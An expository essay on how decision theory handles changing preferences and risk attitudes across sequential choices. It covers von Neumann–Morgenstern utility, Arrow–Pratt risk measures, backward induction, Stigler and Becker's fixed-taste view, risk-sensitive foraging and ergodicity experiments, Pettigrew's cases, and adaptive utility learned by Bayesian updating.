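# Changing preferences and risk attitudes in sequential decisions

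## Preference, utility, risk attitude and choices made in sequence

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together. In its standard form, expected utility theory, the agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights those numbers by probability and takes the option with the highest total. These numbers make up the agent's utility function, which the theory treats as fixed. But people's tastes change, and many choices are made in sequence, with enough time between them for tastes to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so he has to decide whether to value it by his present taste or his future one. Philosophers, economists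 and statisticians disagree about cases like his, but they use much the same concepts.

### From a ranking to a utility function

The basic concept is preference, a ranking of one alternative above, below or level with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once treated pleasure as the basic concept and said that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should use only rankings.

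A utility function can represent a ranking only if the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if the agent can compare any two alternatives. It is transitive if, whenever the agent ranks C at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, she also ranks C at least as high as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone has A, and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A, so she ends up with A again but has lost the fee.

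If a ranking of finitely many things is complete and transitive, one can always assign them numbers so that higher means better. These numbers represent only the order, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

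Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, got round this by asking about gambles as well as sure things, as Frank Ramsey had done in 1926. For example, a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, could be asked what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers 3/4, and Amsterdam's utility is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

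For this to work across all gambles, her preferences need two further properties:

- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, the sum of p × u(outcome) over the possible outcomes. Her preferences then match those of someone who calculates expected utilities, whether or not she does so herself. Critics attack independence more often than the other conditions, and Houlding (2008) notes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that rival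 theories also alter it most often.

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If we instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, and the new function is 4u + 1. More generally, if we replace u by au + b, with a positive, every gamble's expected utility E becomes aE + b, because the probabilities sum to one. The same gamble therefore still has the highest expected utility. Rescaling also preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the difference between Bangkok and Amsterdam is 3/4 of the difference between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

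Because of this freedom, two travellers can have the same utilities even if they feel very differently about the options. They might agree about every gamble among the three cities, although one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only thinks it the least bad of the three. The same is true of one traveller at two dates. To add or average her earlier and later utilities, we need a further assumption that makes them commensurable by putting them on a common scale.

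### A changed preference needs a new utility function

With the best outcome still at 1 and the worst at 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. In January, our traveller's utility for Bangkok is 0.7. She can have Bangkok for certain or enter a raffle with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. The raffle's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she takes Bangkok.

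By June her utility for Bangkok has dropped to 0.4. The raffle is still worth 0.5, so she now prefers it. She still ranks the three cities in the same order, so someone who asked her only about sure outcomes would not notice the change.

The June preferences need a different function, because no rescaling of the January function can represent them. A rescaling au + b that leaves Amsterdam at 0 must have b = 0, and one that also leaves Cardiff at 1 must have a = 1, so Bangkok stays at 0.7.

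Suppose she can choose between Bangkok and a raffle that gives her Cardiff with probability q and Amsterdam otherwise. She picks Bangkok in January if q is below 0.7, and in June if q is below 0.4. Her choice therefore changes only when q is between 0.4 and 0.7. If q is 0.9, for example, she takes the raffle in both months. The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 could mean that she likes Bangkok less, but it could also mean that she likes Cardiff more or dislikes Amsterdam less.

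### Risk aversion and risk proneness

When the outcomes are sums of money instead of cities, the utility function becomes a curve, and its shape determines the agent's attitude to risk. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* credits Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli with the founding observation that each extra dollar adds a little less to a person's utility than the one before.

An agent is risk averse if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, and risk prone if she prefers the gamble. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble, measures how risk averse or risk prone she is. For example, an agent with the concave (downward-bending) utility function u(x) = √x gets an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from an even chance of £100 or nothing. Her certainty equivalent is £25, since √25 = 5, so she would swap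 the gamble for any sure amount above £25. Her risk premium is the £25 difference between the gamble's average payoff of £50 and her certainty equivalent. An agent with the convex (upward-bending) function u(x) = x² has an expected utility of 5,000 for the same gamble and a certainty equivalent of about £71, so he would turn down a sure £60. An agent with a linear utility function has a certainty equivalent of exactly £50 and is risk neutral.

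Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt independently proposed a measure of how sharply the curve bends:

−u″(x) / u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the curve at x, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Replacing u by au + b multiplies both by a, so their ratio doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale. The measure is positive for a risk-averse agent and negative for a risk-prone one. For √x it equals 1/(2x), so this agent becomes less averse to a gamble of a given size as she gets richer. Houlding also recovers the utility function, up to a rescaling, from the measure at every x. Any lasting shift in the measure is therefore a change of preference.

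*Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) describes the Arrow–Pratt measure as local. Houlding works with two utility curves, u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.001x), whose measure is 0.001 at every sum, and u(x) = ln(1 + x), whose measure is 1/(x + 1). Suppose an investor with each curve is offered a venture that costs her last £500 and has a 40% chance of returning £200,000, with nothing otherwise. The certainty equivalent is about £511 on the first curve and £131 on the second, so the first investor buys in and the second keeps her money. For an even chance of £10,000 or £20,000, however, the certainty equivalents are about £10,693 and £14,142, so the first investor is far more cautious. A claim that someone "has become more risk averse" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies over which sums.

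In expected utility theory, a single utility curve represents how much an agent cares about additional money and also determines her attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several writers, including Lara Buchak, who think this is a mistake. The dispute affects how we understand changes in risk attitude. If the standard theory is right, a change in attitude to risk is a change in the utility function. But if agents also weight probabilities, treating a stated chance as larger or smaller than it is, their attitude to risk can change while their utility for money stays the same.

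### Choices in sequence

A decision tree shows a series of choices. It has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, and chance points, where an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome.

Suppose the traveller faces a small decision tree. In January she can pay a fee for a fixed ticket to Bangkok, which she values at 0.65 after the fee, or keep a free voucher. In June she can exchange the voucher for either Bangkok (0.7) or the even-chance raffle (0.5). Backward induction solves the tree by starting at the last choice point. We work out what she will choose there, replace that point with the value of her choice, and move back to the previous point, repeating these steps in a longer tree until we reach the first choice. If her taste doesn't change, she will choose Bangkok in June, so the voucher is worth 0.7, more than the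 ticket's 0.65, and she should keep it.

Suppose instead that she foresees the drop to 0.4. In June she will choose the raffle, which she values in January at 0.5. That is less than 0.65, so she should buy the fixed ticket. Homer's Ulysses is the standard example of this reasoning. He expects the Sirens' song to make him want to stay on their island forever, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast.

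The calculation used the traveller's June utility function to predict her choice and her January function to evaluate it. Backward induction itself does not require the functions to be used this way. In June she will be holding a ticket that she would gladly swap for the raffle, and she may well ask why the decision was based on her January preferences.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to make a later choice, she still prefers the option she had planned to take. The traveller with the falling taste is dynamically inconsistent. But an agent can also be inconsistent without any change in how she values things, so a broken plan does not by itself prove that her tastes have changed. For example, an agent might divide the utility of a reward t days away by 1 + t, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. If she is offered a reward of 10 in five days or one of 15 in six,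 the two count for about 1.7 and 2.1, so she plans to wait for the 15. Five days later, the 10 counts in full and the 15 for only 7.5, so she takes the 10. According to Houlding, Robert Strotz argued that only exponential discounting, which multiplies utility by the same factor for each period of delay, avoids such reversals.

Long trees soon become unmanageable, and the Markov decision process is the usual way to compress them. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. She collects a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). In the version set out in the notes *(Sequential) decision problems*, two histories that end in the same state bring the same rewards, and a stationary policy is a rule that picks the action from the current state alone. The value V of a state under the best policy satisfies

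V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. This is backward induction in a single line. The reward function R is the counterpart of a utility function for single steps, and in machine learning it supplies the numbers that designers build a system to maximise. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy alone, as with utility. Adding a constant to each is riskier: if the agent can end the process early, a bonus for every step is a reason to keep going.

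R depends on the date or the agent's past experience only if the state includes them. We can model a changing taste by including it in the state. Houlding describes a similar method for preferences that depend on the past, in which a "state descriptor" summarises earlier rewards. R is then a fixed function again, but only because we defined the states differently, and the agent's tastes still change as much as before.

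### Four changes that can look alike

In the plain choice between Bangkok and the raffle, the traveller picked Bangkok in January and picks the raffle in June. Liking Bangkok less would explain the switch, but so would three other things.

She may have changed her beliefs. If she learns that the raffle gives her an 80% chance of Cardiff, the raffle's expected utility is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 she still assigns to Bangkok.

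Her circumstances may have changed. Perhaps the friend who was going with her has dropped out. In that case, she turns down going to Bangkok alone in June, which is a different outcome from going with her friend, which she chose in January. Her utilities for the two outcomes, fully described, may not have changed.

She may have learned more about her own taste. Suppose she had never been anywhere like Bangkok, and in January thought it 60% likely that its true utility for her was 0.9 and 40% likely that it was 0.4. Her 0.7 was the weighted average of the two, which is what Houlding means by an adaptive utility. She then spends a week in a similar city and learns that the true utility is 0.4, as it already was in January.

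Her taste itself may also have changed, so that 0.7 was correct in January and 0.4 is correct in June. Most formal models don't allow for this. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that such models let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a model in which preferences can also change without any measurable change in belief, or when an unforeseen possibility comes to light.

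The difference matters most to someone planning ahead. If only her beliefs, circumstances or self-knowledge will change, the traveller in January can endorse what she will do in June, since she would do the same given the same facts. A change of taste removes that agreement. Suppose she holds the voucher and expects to discover by June whether Bangkok is worth 0.9 or 0.4 to her. She will choose Bangkok if it is worth 0.9 and the raffle if it is worth 0.4, so the voucher is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is more than the fixed ticket's 0.65, so she should keep the voucher. If she instead expects her taste for Bangkok to fall from 0.7 to 0.4, she will choose the raffle in June, which makes the voucher worth only 0.5 to her in January, and she should pay for the fixed ticket.

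## The view that the underlying utility never changes

In the last example, the traveller's taste for Bangkok fell from 0.7 to 0.4 and nothing else changed. Some economists and philosophers doubt that this ever happens. In their view, a person has one utility function for life, and apparent changes in it are really changes in her circumstances, including her skills, her past and the state of her body.

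Everyday cases make this view attractive. Pettigrew imagines choosing on Monday which ice cream a friend should deliver on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives him more of it changes. Similarly, someone might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, but we wouldn't say her values had changed.

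The main argument for treating every case this way is that if we can say "her tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails, we can account for any behaviour but predict none of it. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, complain that economists who appeal to a change in tastes abandon the problem to psychologists. Stigler and Becker would keep looking for hidden differences in prices and incomes, because economic theory limits the responses we should expect to those. For example, it predicts that people will generally buy less of something when it becomes more expensive.

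### Fixed tastes and changing skills

Stigler and Becker assume that a household combines market goods with time and skill to produce the things it wants for their own sake, such as the appreciation of music. The utility function covers only these final products and stays the same throughout life.

Their main example comes from Alfred Marshall, who thought that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker keep the utility function U(M, Z) fixed, where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The change happens in how the listener produces M:

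M_j = M(t_j, S_j)

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Here t_j is the time she spends on music in period j, S_j is her skill at appreciating it (her "music capital") and E_j is her education. Past listening raises S_j, so each hour of music yields more appreciation. Suppose an hour gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. If both could have earned £20 in that hour, a unit costs the beginner £20 and the experienced listener £10. (The beginner's true cost is somewhat lower, because her listening also builds skill for later.) The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper for her, not because she has come to like it more.

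Heroin works the other way round, because each dose reduces the euphoria the user gets from later ones. Suppose a dose gives one unit of euphoria at first and only half a unit later, so that the price of a unit doubles. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight then needs sixteen doses instead of ten, but one who cuts back to four units needs only eight. Heroin use therefore grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it responds little to price. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, and not the reverse. They also predict that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption only slightly if the good is harmfully addictive, but considerably if it is beneficially addictive, like music.

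Stigler and Becker extend the approach to advertising and habits. They think advertising changes what consumers believe a product will do for them, and that older people adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new skills. They do not try to explain risk aversion, although they think economists make too many ad hoc assumptions about it.

### Writing the past into the outcome

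Music capital is one way to make utility depend on history. More generally, we can include the past in the description of an outcome and write its utility as u(c, S), where c is what the person consumes now and S summarises her past. S changes over time but the function u doesn't. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) divides S into personal capital, which comes from past experiences, and social capital, which comes from other people's influence.

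Suppose a film is worth 3 to someone on any evening, while an opera is worth 1 if she has never seen one and 6 if she has. With one free evening, she chooses the film. With two, two films are worth 6, one of each is worth 4 in either order, and two operas are worth 1 + 6 = 7. She therefore goes to the opera on the first evening, although she would enjoy a film more that night. On the second evening she prefers another opera, as she had planned. The same function ranks all four combinations on both evenings, so she is dynamically consistent, though an observer might well say that she had acquired a taste for opera.

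An agent who knows that she will keep to her plan has no reason to pay to remove her own later options. Ulysses, however, has himself tied to the mast. Someone who thinks his utility function never changed would have to say either that the song stops him from acting on it, or that struggling against temptation is a bad outcome that the ropes spare him.

### How one goal can produce two attitudes to risk

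A forager has time for one more visit to a food patch before night. The safe patch gives 2 units of food, and the risky patch gives 0 or 4 with equal chance. Only survival counts, so the forager's utility is 1 if it gets enough food to last the night and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is therefore its chance of survival.

| Food needed | Survival chance, safe patch | Survival chance, risky patch | Better choice |
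|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 2 units | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 4 units | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |
| 5 units | 0 | 0 | Either |

Both patches give 2 units on average, so an animal that needs 2 should be risk averse and one that needs 4 should be risk prone. If we inferred a utility function for food from each animal's choices, we would get two functions, one that jumps at 2 units and one that jumps at 4. But suppose any animal needs total reserves of 6 units to last the night, and the first already has 4 while the second has 2. Then a single utility function for reserves, with a jump at 6, explains both choices.

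The general version of this result is the energy budget rule, which Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, trace to a 1981 model of small birds in winter. A bird starts with reserves x₀, gains g units per hour on average for T hours, and needs x_s to survive the night. If its total gain follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its chance of survival is

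Φ( (x₀ + gT − x_s) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the bird expects to finish above the threshold, the top of the fraction is positive and a smaller σ improves its chances. If it expects to finish below, a larger σ does. For example, a bird that expects to finish one unit above the threshold survives with probability 84% if σ is 1 and 69% if σ is 2. For a bird that expects to finish one unit below, the figures are 16% and 31%.

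A second threshold complicates the rule. In one of Houston and Rosenström's examples, survival is worth 5 and survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7. A fixed food source guarantees only survival, so it is worth 5. A moderately variable source guarantees survival and allows reproduction half the time, so it is worth 6. A highly variable source gives an even chance of reproduction or starvation, so it is worth 3.5. The animal should choose the moderately variable source, as rufous hummingbirds did in one experiment.

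### Whether animals follow the energy budget rule

The first evidence was favourable. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a 1980 experiment in which Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. It reports that the utility functions fitted to the birds' choices were concave when the birds had plenty of energy and convex when they were short of it.

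Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, tested almost exactly the choice in the table. They trained lizards to associate one colour of dish with two mealworms and another with an even chance of none or four. They then offered choices every day to 24 lizards (the satiated group) and only after 48 hours without food to 22 others (the starved group). Over 28 trials, in some of which the lizards made no choice, the satiated group chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. The starved group chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

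This is the predicted reversal, but it is modest. Each group chose its favoured dish only about 57% of the time, whereas an animal that strictly followed the rule would always choose the better option. Banerjee and Thaker also did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, so we don't know whether the starved lizards were below a survival threshold.

Other results fit the rule less well. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky patches when the travel time between patches was short but were neutral when it was long. They became more tolerant of risk in the poorer environment, as the rule suggests, but did not become risk prone. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the animals' energy budget.

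The view also has trouble explaining how choices depend on earlier wins and losses. An animal that gambles because it is short of food should keep gambling after a loss, because its shortage is now worse. Yet monkeys and people often return to a gamble after a win and abandon it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström describe an experiment in which gorillas and orangutans were risk neutral when a single cup might hide the food, but risk prone when the food was under one of several cups. The chance of a reward was the same in both cases, so neither hunger nor the odds explain the difference.

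Houston and Rosenström reject the energy budget rule as a general account of foraging, but they don't conclude that natural selection is irrelevant to these choices. An animal's best choice may also depend on predators, breeding and the conditions in which its species evolved, and experimenters may have predicted a switch where a fuller model would not.

### Gambles that add and gambles that multiply

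People's attitudes to risk might also vary because they have a fixed goal of making their wealth grow. Suppose a coin toss increases your wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. On average, each toss multiplies wealth by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, but over many tosses this average growth comes from a few very lucky players. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you start with £1,000 and get fifty of each, you end up with about £5.

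Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that the right way to value a gamble depends on how its results accumulate. When each gamble adds or subtracts a sum of money, a person's long-run growth depends on the average change in wealth, so she should act as if her utility function were linear. When gambles multiply wealth, growth depends on the average change in the logarithm of wealth, so she should act as if her utility function were logarithmic. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) likewise holds that a person who maximises growth can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser whose utility function depends on how wealth changes.

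*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 18 people over two days. Each participant received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) at the start of each day and learned how nine images affected that sum. On one day, the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner. On the other, they multiplied the sum by factors between roughly a half and two. Participants then made 312 choices between two gambles, where each gamble gave an even chance of two images. They did not see the results as they played, and at the end of the day the experimenters applied ten randomly selected outcomes to their money.

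Meder and colleagues estimated a risk aversion parameter η, the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.001, with a 95% credible interval from 0.829 to 1.172, and every participant was more risk averse on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues interpret this as a stable preference for growth in two different environments, which would support the view that the underlying utility never changes.

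The raw choices match the predictions less closely. Linear and logarithmic utility recommended different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants followed logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but 49% of the time on the additive day, when they should mostly have followed linear utility.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised an early draft of the experiment on three grounds:

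- **The payment.** The analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one and its result were paid out, but participants received only the final sum. The estimates therefore need not describe how they valued the money they took home.
- **Unknown odds.** Participants could not work out how their choices affected the chances of different final sums, and this was harder on the multiplicative day. They may have been more cautious because they disliked not knowing the odds.
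- **Probability weighting.** The analysis assumed that people treated a 50% chance as 50%. Suppose someone with linear utility gives the better outcome of any such gamble a weight of 0.4. She values an even chance of 90 or 10 at 42 and an even chance of 60 or 40 at 48, so she looks risk averse although her utility function is a straight line.

The second criticism is the most serious for the claim about growth because it offers another explanation for the increased caution. Meder and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned the images less well on the multiplicative day, but participants could know every image and still be unsure of the combined effect of hundreds of choices.

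Doctor and colleagues also doubt that growth is a sensible goal in general. They compare two processes that start from $10,000 and run for three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of almost total ruin, so the chance of ending with $10 million is better than 99.9%. If the ruin is severe enough, the first process has the higher average growth rate, yet almost everyone would choose the second.

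### Can anything refute the view?

If we can describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, a fixed utility function can fit any behaviour. The person in the money pump prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. We could say that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes, and do the same for B and C. No outcome then appears in more than one of her choices, so there is no cycle, and we can assign utilities that fit all three choices. But we can't use these utilities to predict what she will do in a new choice.

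Stigler and Becker accept much of this. They say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and even call it trivial, since it is only a recommendation to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible. They want it judged by whether it produces useful predictions. That is a reasonable standard for a research programme, but meeting it would not show that tastes never change.

Evidence could disprove particular versions of the view, provided that someone specifies the relevant circumstances in advance and measures them separately from the choices they are meant to explain. Stigler and Becker's account of addiction can meet this condition because economists can estimate the elasticity of demand from price changes. The energy budget rule can also meet it because, as Houston and Rosenström point out, biologists define an animal's reproductive value by its survival and offspring, whereas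 economists usually infer utility from choices. The switch that the rule predicts did not appear in most of the 35 studies.

The rival hypothesis is that the utility function itself changes with experience, as in Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's model. Such a model can also fit any set of choices unless it specifies how the utility function changes. Deciding between the two hypotheses requires tests that separate learning from a change in utility, since both can fit past choices well.

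### Pettigrew's objection

The view also implies that Erik should keep his £50, because he values physical pleasure throughout his life and a theme park trip at ninety probably won't give him any. Pettigrew agrees with this advice but objects that the same reasoning fails when people's deeper values change.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions, but police work would make her value conformity much more. It is hard to name one thing, like pleasure, that she values throughout. The most natural candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. We would then score each moment of her life by her preferences at that moment and add up the scores.

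Pettigrew thinks that scoring each moment separately, by the values a person has at that moment, makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. Suppose Aneri would keep her present values if she worked in conservation, and the work would be worth 6 a year to her. Joining the police would change her values, and police work would be worth 7 a year by her new values but only 2 by her present ones. If each moment is scored separately, she must join the police, however far her new values are from her present ones.

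His other example is Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but doesn't enjoy writing. She expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished, so she will never have it while she still wants it. The novel therefore adds nothing to her score at any moment, and on this view she should not write it. Pettigrew finds this implausible, since it is surely rational to work towards something you value.

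The best reply, which Pettigrew discusses in a footnote, is to use Chinara's preferences at each moment to evaluate her whole life instead of only that moment. While she is writing, she places a high value on a life that includes the finished book, and this value now counts in favour of that life. Pettigrew does not object to this version, but only because it is a form of his own theory. Chinara's preferences still change from moment to moment, and the average of them that she uses to make decisions stays fixed.

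The reply helps Aneri less. If she spends one year with her present values and 29 with those of a police officer, the average value of the police career is (2 + 29 × 7) / 30, or about 6.8, which is still more than 6. Her present values could change the result only if they had more than an equal share of the weight.

Whether Erik should pay the £50 depends on what he wants. If he only wants the thrill, a trip at ninety won't provide it, and he should still refuse. But if he wants his life to include riding a roller coaster at ninety, that wish counts for every year he holds it, and paying may be reasonable after all.

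## The view that the utility is fixed but must be learned by trying

Erik may not know which of these he wants. People are often unsure of their own tastes, especially for things they have never tried. Houlding quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Some decision theorists therefore treat a person's utility function as fixed but partly unknown to her. On this view, if she changes her mind about cheese, she has learned about a taste she already had.

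Standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot point out in *Adaptive Utility* (1987) that it makes no provision for revising utilities. In the 1970s, they had proposed treating an unknown utility like any other unknown quantity. Houlding later worked out the theory's foundations and extended it from two decisions to any number.

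### The formula

The agent lists the utility functions that might be hers and labels each with a value of θ, which Houlding calls her state of mind. If θ is her true state of mind, the utility of an outcome r is u(r | θ). The adaptive utility of r is the expectation of this over θ:

U(r) = Σ P(θ) × u(r | θ)

Here P(θ) is the probability she gives to θ, and the sum runs over all the candidates. After an experience z, such as a first taste of cheese, she updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

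P(θ | z) = P(z | θ) × P(θ) / P(z)

The candidate functions stay the same, and so does the true θ, which she cannot choose. Only the weights change.

For a single decision, this view adds nothing to the standard theory. Someone unsure of her utility function should choose as if she were certain that it was U. The view's recommendations differ from those of the standard theory only when she will face a later decision and can use what she has learned.

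### An apple or a banana

Houlding's main example is a shopper who buys a piece of fruit for lunch. She has often eaten apples, which are worth 1 to her, but has never eaten a banana. A banana is worth either 0 or 2 to her, and she will learn which by eating one. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth 0. The banana's adaptive utility is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so if she is buying only one lunch, she should choose the apple.

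Now suppose she is buying lunch on two days. If she starts with a banana, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.6, the banana is worth 0. She buys an apple the next day and gets 1 in total.
- With probability 0.4, the banana is worth 2. She buys another the next day and gets 4 in total.

Her expected total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 if she starts with the banana, compared with 2 for two apples, so she should start with the banana. The first banana is worth only 0.8 as food, but the information it provides is worth another 0.4, because knowing her taste raises the expected value of the second lunch from 1 to 1.4. She gains nothing by waiting until the second day to try the banana, because she would have no later lunch at which to use the knowledge.

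More generally, if she thinks the banana is worth 0 with probability p and has n lunches to buy, starting with a banana gives her p(n − 1) + 2n(1 − p). This exceeds the value of n apples if p is less than n/(n + 1). The limit is 2/3 for two lunches and rises towards 1 as n grows. Even a shopper who is 90% sure she won't like bananas should try one if she has at least ten lunches to buy. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

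One banana may be a poor guide, since it could be under-ripe. Suppose one banana correctly indicates whether she likes bananas only 70% of the time. After a good one, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she likes bananas from 0.4 to 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61, and she buys another. After a bad one, the probability falls to 0.22 and she goes back to apples. With two lunches, starting with a banana is now worth about 1.9, so she should stick to apples. With three, it is worth about 3.04, so she should start with a banana.

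Cyert and DeGroot suggested that a person might notice only whether an experience was better or worse than she expected. Houlding applies this idea to a manager whose machine is out of order half the time. She can replace it at a cost of 1.5 now, 1 in the second period or 0.5 in the third and last. She doesn't know how much the breakdowns will bother her, but expects to lose about 0.51 in each period that she keeps the machine. Going by that estimate alone, she should replace it immediately, since every other plan has an expected loss of more than 1.5. But after one period she will know whether the breakdowns bothered her more or less than she expected, and she can replace the machine only if they bothered her more. The expected loss from this plan is about 1.4, so she should wait.

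### When the information will arrive anyway

Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning should affect the first choice even if the person will get the same information whatever they choose. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, and in the fruit example he is right. If the shop gives every customer a free slice of banana on the first day, the second lunch is worth 1.4 whichever fruit she buys first, so she should buy the apple, just as she would if she had only one lunch.

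However, Houlding's rule fails, and Cyert and DeGroot are right, when the first choice limits the later ones. Take the traveller who expected to discover by June whether Bangkok was worth 0.9 or 0.4 to her, and suppose that she will discover this whatever she does in January. Her voucher is worth 0.74, but it would be worth only 0.7 if she expected to learn nothing. A fixed ticket worth 0.72 after the fee would therefore be a good purchase if she expected to learn nothing, but it is a bad one given that she expects to learn.

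Economists call her reason for keeping the voucher a preference for flexibility. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend a 1979 analysis of it by David Kreps. They study agents who first choose a set of options and later choose an option from it, and give conditions under which such an agent acts as if she had coherent beliefs about her possible future preferences. The set of these preferences is essentially unique, so in principle an observer can infer which tastes she thinks she might turn out to have. But the observer can't infer whether she keeps her options open because she expects to discover her taste or because she expects it to change.

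### Putting the candidates on one scale

Under the shopper's first candidate utility function, an apple was worth 1 and a banana 0. Under her second, an apple was worth 1 and a banana 2. If we multiply the second function by 4 and subtract 3, an apple is still worth 1 but a banana is worth 5. The new function represents the same preferences as the old one, but the banana's adaptive utility is now 0.4 × 5 = 2 instead of 0.8, so she should buy it even if she has only one lunch.

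Boutilier (2003), who calls the average "expected expected utility", points out that decisions based on it depend on how we represent each utility function. Adding a constant to one candidate doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, but multiplying one candidate by a number can. To put the candidates on a common scale, the shopper has to decide how much the difference between an apple and a banana matters if she likes bananas, compared with how much it matters if she doesn't.

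Boutilier's solution, as Houlding describes it, assumes that all candidates agree on the best and worst outcomes. We can then set the best to 1 and the worst to 0 in each function. This does not work for the shopper if apples and bananas are the only outcomes, since the best fruit under one candidate is the worst under the other. The solution also rules out the possibility that she would get more out of the best outcome with one taste than with the other.

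Houlding instead asks the agent to rank combinations of an outcome and a taste. The best combination gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any other combination, he asks which gamble between those two would be equally good, as with the traveller and Bangkok. The agent needs to answer this question only for the best and worst outcomes under each candidate utility function, because those two numbers fix its scale. Houlding shows that if she accepts the standard axioms for these combinations too, she should maximise adaptive utility.

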